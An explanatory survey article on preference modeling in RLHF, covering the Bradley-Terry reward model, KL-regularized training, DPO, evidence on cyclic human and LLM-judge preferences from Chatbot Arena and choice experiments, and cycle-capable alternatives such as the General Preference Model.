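# Open problems in preference modeling for RLHF: cycles, drift, confounding, uncertainty and competing objectives

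## How human choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. People compare pairs of outputs, and a statistical model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the AI to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a 2017 experiment as the method's main starting point. In that experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play. OpenAI applied the idea to following instructions with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and later used nearly the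 same method for ChatGPT, which made RLHF widely known.

The InstructGPT recipe has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect people's choices and fit the reward model to predict them. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

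### From a choice to a score

In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks a language model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. This question is the prompt, and the model produces two responses. Response A advises a polite apology, an explanation and a new date. Response B advises the student to plead a busy week, since professors "have to deal with it". An annotator picks A, and the record of that choice is a comparison label. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training usually uses only which response they chose.

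The next task is to turn such labels into a reward model, a learned function that gives each response one number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. For this, developers have mostly relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the given prompt. Equivalently, if p is the probability of choosing A, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) equal A's score minus the other response's score.

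Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older idea in the study of choice, that each annotator perceives a response's score plus a random error and picks the response that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. This derivation treats disagreement as error. If 73 annotators out of 100 choose A, then on this account the other 27 have misperceived a score that they share with the majority.

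Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices were probable. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Training minimizes the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. For three score gaps the formulas give:

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A | Odds | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
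|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

With 73 votes out of 100 for A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, where the predicted share matches the observed one. If all 100 annotators choose A, no finite gap is best, because widening the gap always lowers the loss further. Real datasets, however, tend to have only one or a few labels for each of very many pairs, so the score of A depends heavily on what the reward model has learned from other prompts and responses. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a number.

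The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. These differences also add up. Suppose 73% of annotators choose A over B, and 73% choose B over a third response, C. Each preference corresponds to a gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model must predict that 88% would choose A over C, even if no one has compared them. This additivity lets a modest number of comparisons rank many responses, but it assumes much more about people than that their preferences are consistent.

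### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step the language model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response drawn from the policy and π₀ is a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference. The number β sets the weight of this KL penalty. Developers include it because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want: if training pushes too hard, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

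The problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by Z, a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A and B were the only possible responses to the student, the reference model gave A, the polite one, a probability of 20%, and the fitted gap is 1. The optimal policy then produces A 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A light penalty therefore turns a 73-to-27 split among annotators into near certainty. Without any penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this as "preference collapse", because the output then no longer reflects minority preferences.

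Developers can't compute Z for a real language model because it sums over every possible text, so they approximate the solution by sampling responses and updating the policy. In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. An update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

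Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparison labels, with no separate reward model. It uses the exact solution to work out score gaps from the policy. If a policy is optimal for some set of scores, the gap between A and B must equal β · log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π₀(B)), where Z has canceled out. In the example with β = 1, a policy that has moved A from 20% to 40% and B from 80% to 60% implies a gap of about 1, which matches the scores. DPO puts this expression in place of the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. Raheja and Pochhi point out that this removes one approximation, that a reward model generalizes to new responses, but keeps another, that choices between pairs can be converted into one score per response.

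### What the standard model assumes

The formula r(A) takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Almost everything that can go wrong with it comes from what it leaves out. Its assumptions are these:

- Each response has one score. The reward model returns a bare number both for a reply that resembles thousands in its training data and for one that resembles none, which hides how far anyone should trust it.
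- Preferences contain no cycles. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and the fit settles on a compromise without any warning.
- Preferences stay fixed. A label from two years ago counts exactly as much as one from this morning, so the model averages over any change in what people want.
- Nothing outside the record influences the choice. Perhaps the annotators who picked A were mostly teachers, or picked it because it was longer; the fit books either influence as quality.
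- There is one objective. Response A is more courteous and B is more concise, and a single number fixes a rate of exchange between the two virtues that nobody deliberately chose.

The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences obey four axioms, some utility function represents them, and choosing rationally amounts to maximizing its expected value. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options, and transitivity means that the rankings never form a cycle. Continuity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them.

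In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that practitioners rely on this theorem even though essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, can become intransitive when the material is complex, and have many dimensions. Even if the axioms held for every annotator, the theorem would establish less than RLHF needs. It applies to a single agent, whereas a reward model pools the choices of many people. It also doesn't specify how often a person with a given utility function will pick the worse option by mistake, so the Bradley-Terry model adds an assumption about this.

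Even so, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and the record of the chatbots trained with it supports him. A model can rank most pairs correctly even if its assumptions about how people choose are wrong. But training then searches for the highest-scoring responses, and may well find ones the model has ranked wrongly.

### Preference models in 2026

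A learned preference model predicts which of two responses people will choose, and the single-score reward model is one kind. Laboratories now use preference models alongside other sources of reward. Where a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or code that must pass tests, they use the check itself. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its model first on many tasks with such verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF, as a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company put chat and safety in the same verifiable-reward stage as mathematics and code, so the two kinds of training have become hard to distinguish.

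For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict, instead of plain Bradley-Terry reward models. NVIDIA trained one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), arguing that generative reward models generalize better and leave the policy less room to exploit their errors. The training data still included two sets of human comparisons, along with synthetic safety examples. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, the generative reward model takes a conversation and two candidate responses, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA runs it on every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt, combines the results into rewards, and adds a bonus for good responses that are also concise.

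DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and dropped scalar reward models from its post-training. The language model being trained also grades responses, using written rubrics, which are checklists for a given prompt. Reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answers together. DeepSeek reports that this method performs better with only a small, varied set of human annotations. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It has hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as clear and well-organized writing.

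Cost explains much of the shift toward AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human annotator. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a language model's judgment less than a cent. But *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) collects evidence that LLM judges favor longer responses, the option that comes first, and text from their own family of models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. He sees no sign that AI labels have fully replaced human ones, though the proportions of each used in leading models are not public.

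Much of the older structure remains after these substitutions. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both train with versions of GRPO, which needs a score for each response to compare with the group's average. A judge may compare two responses at length, and a rubric may have ten criteria, but each response has a single score by the time the policy is updated.

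## Do human preferences form cycles?

Scores can put a set of responses in the right order as long as people's preferences among them contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cycles can arise in three ways. One person may use different criteria in different comparisons, judging by accuracy when two answers differ a lot in accuracy and by style when they don't. In a group, majority votes on each pair may form a cycle even if each person's ranking is consistent. Choices may also be noisy. Someone who flipped a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A count of cycles therefore means little without an estimate of how many to expect from noise.

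### Weak and strong transitivity

People who see the same pair twice often choose differently, so researchers test transitivity on shares of choices. Write P(A,B) for the share of choices that go to A over B, and suppose that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half. Two conditions then appear throughout the literature:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

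The Bradley-Terry model demands more than either, because its log-odds must add up exactly. In the earlier example 73% of annotators chose A over B and 73% chose B over C. Four possible results for A against C then look like this:

| Share choosing A over C | Fits Bradley-Terry? | Strong transitivity? | Weak transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | yes | yes | yes |
| 80% | no | yes | yes |
| 60% | no | no | yes |
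| 40% | no | no | no |

Only the last row is a cycle. Much of the evidence against single scores is of the milder kind shown in the middle rows.

### How consistent people outvote one another

Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. Maria ranks them A, B, C, Tom ranks them B, C, A, and Ines ranks them C, A, B. Maria and Ines prefer A to B, Maria and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Ines prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle, even though each annotator's preferences are consistent. Social scientists call this the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who analyzed it in 1785.

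Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a cycle must sum to zero, because they equal the score gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which cancel. But if two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each comparison has log-odds of 0.69, and the three sum to 2.08.

### The dispute over individuals

A single person can produce the same shares. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. Each pair comes up 30 times. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and always picks the nearest place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day,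 but her choices over the term violate weak stochastic transitivity.

Experiments reporting cycles in human preferences go back to the psychologist Amos Tversky. In 1969 he asked each participant to choose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with decoys in between. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it most of the time, and by that measure he found cycles. He proposed that some people ignore a small difference in one attribute and decide by another, but switch to the first once the difference is large enough to notice. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed his data and argued that consistent preferences plus error could explain the results.

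Regenwetter and colleagues went further. They treated each person as carrying a mixture of consistent rankings and drawing one of them for each choice, as the advisor does. Any such mixture must satisfy what they call the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The advisor's shares give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. Their second advisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majorities contain no cycle, but his sum is 1.1, which fails. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce his choices, because any mixture that matched his first two rates would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. When they applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, they found violations about as often as a 5% false-alarm rate would predict. They concluded that preferences are generally transitive, even in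 experiments designed to elicit cycles.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a reply, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but showed that the triangle inequality could not rule them out. Suppose a participant makes all three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she prefers the exact reverse. Every round is a cycle, yet overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% of the time and A over C 34% of the time. These shares are almost the same as the advisor's, and they pass the test. To tell the two women apart, a researcher needs to know which choices each of them made in the same round. Tversky's surviving data no longer contain that information.

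Someone with perfectly consistent preferences can also fail the test. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who always prefers A to B to C but makes mistakes 5% of the time on A against B and B against C, and 25% of the time on A against C. Her sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. Shares of choices alone therefore can't distinguish cycles from changing moods or mistakes.

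The proposed solution uses response times. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people make more mistakes on close decisions and also take longer over them, so mistakes should tend to be slow. For each pair, the method compares how often a person chose A within some time limit with how often the same person chose B within that limit. If A is ahead at every possible limit, the method counts the preference for A as genuine. This provably works for any distribution of errors, provided that they average out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices. The proof also covers people like the advisor, because the average strengths of her preferences still add up along a chain. So if every pair in a cycle passes this test, errors can't explain the cycle.

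One participant who passed chose between pairs of three gambles: a 41% chance of $400, a 38% chance of $425 and a 35% chance of $450. This person chose the $400 gamble over the $425 one 65% of the time, and the $425 gamble over the $450 one 90% of the time, each time giving up $25 in prize money for a chance of winning three percentage points higher. But they chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. The most common cycles followed this pattern, in which people prefer the safer gamble when the differences are small but the larger prize when they compare the two ends of the chain.

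Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing sets of gambling choices, one from 2015 and one from 2010. The percentages are averages across participants:

| | 2015 data | 2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Potential cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of those violations made up only of fast choices | 54% | 90% |
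| Share of those violations that the full method confirmed | 19% | 40% |

"Fast" here means faster than the participant's own median, and the paper presents that row only as a rough intuition. The last row is the most reliable, but it is a lower bound because the unconfirmed violations could be either errors or real cycles that the method could not settle. Among the sets where the method settled every pair in a potential cycle, 19% in the 2015 data and 14% in the 2010 data were genuinely cyclic.

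This is good evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences, at least about gambles. The implications for annotators are less clear. Both experiments were designed to study violations of transitivity, and each option consisted of just two numbers. Someone comparing two long responses spends much of the time reading, which would probably make decision speed a less reliable measure of strength of preference. The method also needs repeated choices by the same person, which RLHF datasets seldom contain.

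### When many responses compete

Voting cycles need no inconsistency in anyone, so for groups the open question is how common they are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that they become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version of their theorem, each of at least three annotators has a strict ranking of n responses, drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Then

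probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The more general version allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight, and an annotator's ranking starts with a random draw in which a response's chance of coming top is proportional to its weight. Further draws from the remaining responses fill the lower places. As long as all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the same bound holds, with constants that depend on the limits and on the number of annotators.

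With only three responses, cycles are unusual. In a simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. But ten responses contain 120 sets of three, any of which could form a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that as the number of responses, n, grows, it becomes unlikely that any response beats all the others by majority vote. With three annotators, the probability of such a winner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

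They present the result as a fundamental limit on RLHF, which seems stronger than the theorem supports. Under their weighted model, a randomly drawn annotator ranks one response above another with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a population that follows the model has no cycles if the weights differ. The cycles appear because a small panel does not match the population exactly. Since the weights must stay within fixed limits, many responses become nearly tied as their number grows, and the panel's majorities on those pairs are close to coin flips. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, adding enough people to the panel would make these cycles disappear. Adding people would not remove the cycle that Maria, Tom and Ines produce if each of them stands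 for a third of the population, but the theorem does not show how common such populations are.

### What Chatbot Arena votes reveal

We can check this against real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The match to RLHF isn't exact, because these votes rank models across many prompts, whereas a reward model ranks responses to one prompt. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined four Arena datasets, covering text, web search, vision and image generation, and found an overall winner in each. Weak stochastic transitivity held for text and search but failed for vision and image generation. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in all four.

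In the vision data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp, beat every other model. The image data contain a cycle of three models with majorities of 51%, 52% and 52%, while the overall winner took between 60% and 74% of the votes against each of its seven rivals. Sampling error could easily produce margins as thin as those within the cycle. A leaderboard is also more likely to have an overall winner than the theorem's setting, because it has a limited number of models and the best one may be well ahead. In that case, cycles can occur among the other models even when voters agree on which model is best.

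Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether Arena votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model by more than chance, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the pairs' log-odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a leftover part that circulates around loops, like the 2.08 in the voting example. The leftover made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. To find out how much noise alone would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from it and did the same calculation on each. The leftover averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

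The scores miss a real but small effect, which reduces predictive accuracy by about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for noise. Xing suggests that the effect arises because voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, though pooling votes from different people on different prompts could also produce it. The test checks whether log-odds sum to zero around loops, and this can fail even when majority preferences form no cycle.

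### Sibling models break the rule without a cycle

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a specific failure of this sort. It analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to test whether the same formula fits both closely related and unrelated models. In its model, the log-odds for a pair equal k times the difference between the two scores, with k set to 1 for unrelated models. The estimated k was 1.37 for different versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

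Meta's Llama 3 models are an example of how this breaks the scoring rule. The 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. In log-odds, the direct gap is 0.61 and the implied gap is 0.42. The log-odds around a loop from the large model to the small one, then to a third model and back, therefore sum to about 0.19, while the scoring rule requires zero. This is not a cycle, because the larger model wins on both estimates, which differ only in how much better it is.

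Choice theorists predicted this long ago. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so even a slight advantage in the few details where they differ can decide a comparison between them. Comparisons between unrelated models depend more on taste. The correction for siblings held up after controlling for prompt topic and model release date, and a smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a result in the same direction. The figure for versions, however, depends on how one counts ties. It falls to 1.21 when the analysis keeps all ties, partly because voters call more ties between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%).

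This study also gives the best indication that cycles matter little on the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues tried several more flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles. None improved on plain Bradley-Terry by more than about 0.02% on held-out votes, and they did worse than it on pairs of language models that were absent from the fitting data. Even the correction for siblings left the order of the leaderboard almost unchanged.

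The implication for reward models is less clear. Two responses from the same policy to the same prompt are closely related, so the Bradley-Terry loss might misjudge the gap between them. This is a hypothesis. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same policy gave a k of 1.17, but the effect did not appear when the training portion of the data was analyzed alone.

### Cycles in language models used as judges

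Developers now get many of their comparison labels from language models. Xu and colleagues showed in 2025 that LLM judges also produce cycles, and that a model's rank can depend on which baseline the judge compares it with. Most researchers treated this as random error around one underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. These are much smaller than the leading models.

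Each model repeatedly compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks. Two tasks were factual: choosing the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose the funnier joke and decided whom a runaway car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the question. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with what a single ranking plus independent noise would produce. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and significant violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

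OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, had a true cycle in its preferences. It would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The overall test, however, checks for strong transitivity, which can fail without a cycle. The test also assumes that each item's noise is independent, whereas the Arena results suggest that similar options share some of their noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate shared noise from their own explanation.

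That explanation is that each model draws on several consistent rankings, much as the advisor did. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted the held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On the factual tasks, the extra rankings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of the sets of three that included Denver, compared with 5.7% across the whole task.

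The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, follows neither pattern closely. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking on this task, and it resembles the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68. A developer who used it in place of human annotators would get more consistent labels but lose the second ranking, which has 26% of the weight in the human data. The mixture draws a ranking separately for each comparison, so it can't distinguish a population divided into camps from individuals who change their minds.

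## What single-score models lose on cyclic preferences, and what can replace them

When comparison labels contain a cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit still gives each response a single score, and training still pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses. For three responses, we can work out these scores by hand.

### What the fit does with a cycle

Xing gives an exact condition for when scores can reproduce the data. If the comparisons link all the responses, such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The voting example showed why no scores fit when a loop has a nonzero sum. When every loop sums to zero, we can give one response a score of 0 and find the others by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons, because all chains from the first response to a given response have the same total.

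Some datasets pass this test because of how developers built them. In some synthetic datasets, the preferred response always comes from one source, such as a strong model, and the rejected response comes independently from another, such as a weak model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry model can represent such data exactly. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how much more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad source. Such data therefore contain no cycles, regardless of how people would have judged the same responses.

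For data that fail the test, Pukdee and colleagues show what the fit recovers. The average Bradley-Terry loss splits into two parts:

average loss = constant + weighted average of KL(p ‖ q).

For each pair, p is the share of labels in the data that favor the first response, and q is the share that the scores predict. KL(p ‖ q) is the same divergence used in the KL penalty, applied here to these two shares: p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so errors on frequently compared pairs count for more. The scores affect only the KL term of the loss, so fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model that is closest, by this weighted divergence, to the preferences in the data.

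In the voting cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. At the best fit, the model predicts each response's actual number of wins. If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, every response wins half of its comparisons, so all three scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair despite the two-thirds majorities, and the optimal policy is identical to the reference model.

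Now suppose that annotators compare A with B twice as often as the other two pairs, with the same preferences as before:

| Pair | Share in the data | Predicted share, equal numbers of comparisons | Predicted share, A and B compared twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 47% |

The extra comparisons give A more wins and B more losses, which produces the ranking A, C, B. This ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, and it exists only because of how the developer chose the pairs.

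Xing also derives a rule of thumb for how much such a fit increases the prediction loss. For small log-odds, the increase is about one-eighth of the average squared log-odds in the part that no scores can reproduce. In the voting cycle with equal comparisons, that part is 0.69 on every pair, so the rule gives an increase of 0.060 nats per comparison. The exact figure is 0.057 nats, or 0.082 bits. The misfit Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes, after a correction for noise, is about a sixtieth of this.

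### A wrong ranking without a cycle

Scores can also mislead when most annotators prefer the better response in every pair. In an example from Xing, the true ranking of three responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, in some small unit. Annotators might produce such data if they easily notice C's flaws when comparing it with B but mostly miss them when comparing it with A.

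The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 1, 5 and −1. They sum to 5 rather than 0, so no scores fit them exactly. For small log-odds, the closest Bradley-Terry model minimizes the sum of squared errors. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the error is 5/3 on each pair. The fitted gap between A and B is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, so B scores higher than A. With C at 0, the scores are 8/3 for A and 10/3 for B.

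The reversal doesn't depend on the unit being tiny. With a unit of 0.4, the exact fit is:

| Pair | Share in the data | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

A beats both of the others, but the model ranks B first. A policy trained with a light KL penalty would produce mostly B.

Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants the scores to measure. Against an opponent drawn at random from the other two responses, B wins 64% of the time and A wins 60%. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this average win rate. That is a reasonable way to choose a winner, and voting theorists have defended it for centuries, but it is wrong here because B's high average comes from a flaw in C that annotators happened to notice.

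### Comparing responses two at a time

The most direct replacement for a reward model is a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one will be preferred. Its predictions don't have to be transitive, so it can represent a cycle. However, it is slow because it needs one pass for each pair of responses, while a reward model needs one for each response. Comparing five responses takes 10 passes instead of 5, and comparing 64 takes 2,016 instead of 64.

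Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a language model's prediction can also change when the two responses swap places, because the model processes text in order. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results would give consistent predictions but take twice the compute. NVIDIA apparently finds the extra compute acceptable for small groups, since it uses pairwise judging in Nemotron-Cascade 2.

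### Preferences as angles

Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, the General Preference Model. It reads each response once, as a reward model does, but returns a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into a prediction. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of choosing A over B are

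s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B only changes the sign of this expression, a property called skew symmetry. The predicted preference between two responses therefore doesn't depend on which comes first.

Geometrically, the formula equals the length of A's vector times the length of B's, times the sine of the angle from A counterclockwise to B. A response therefore beats any response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to any response less than half a turn clockwise from it.

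This model can represent a cycle. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, their vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each response is 120° behind the next, and the sine of 120° is 0.87. The log-odds are therefore 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Shrinking the radius to 0.89 gives the two-thirds majorities of the voting cycle.

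The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every response, which reduces the formula to a₁ − b₁, the difference between two scores. More complicated patterns need more dimensions, which the model groups into pairs. It applies the same formula to each pair and adds the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that with enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any set of preferences among a fixed number of responses.

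The paper tests this on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In one cycle, a different quality decided each of the three comparisons. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices in all four cyclic datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but any ranking of three responses must get at least one comparison in a cycle wrong, so no single-score model could have exceeded 67%. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles when they are present, but because these cycles were constructed, it doesn't show how common they are in real preference data.

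### Adding a score back

Two dimensions are too few to represent a common pattern in which three responses, A, B and C, form a cycle and a fourth, D, beats them all, as Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp did with three other models in the Arena's vision data. D can beat all three only if they lie within the half circle ahead of it, but responses in a cycle have to spread around the whole circle. Four dimensions can represent the pattern, with the cycle in one plane and D's advantage in another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, argue that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles still can't be represented together with an overall winner.

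Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response both a score and a vector:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A,B),

where c is the formula of the General Preference Model. If all vectors have length 1, c always lies between −1 and 1. Giving D a score 2 points above the others therefore guarantees it log-odds of at least 1, or a win rate of at least 73%, against each of them, and A, B and C can still form their cycle.

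The idea rests on a theorem from game theory. Any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a part in which no response has an advantage on average. For the log-odds of 1, 1 and 5, the scores are 8/3 for A, 10/3 for B and 0 for C, which give the same misleading ranking as before. The scores alone put the log-odds of A over B at −2/3, and the other part adds 5/3 to bring them back to 1. A developer who looked only at the scores would still think that B was best.

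In practice, the trained model doesn't separate the two parts cleanly. A clean split requires the vectors to average to zero, but in a small model that Huang and colleagues checked, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the part meant for cycles also contained some of the ranking.

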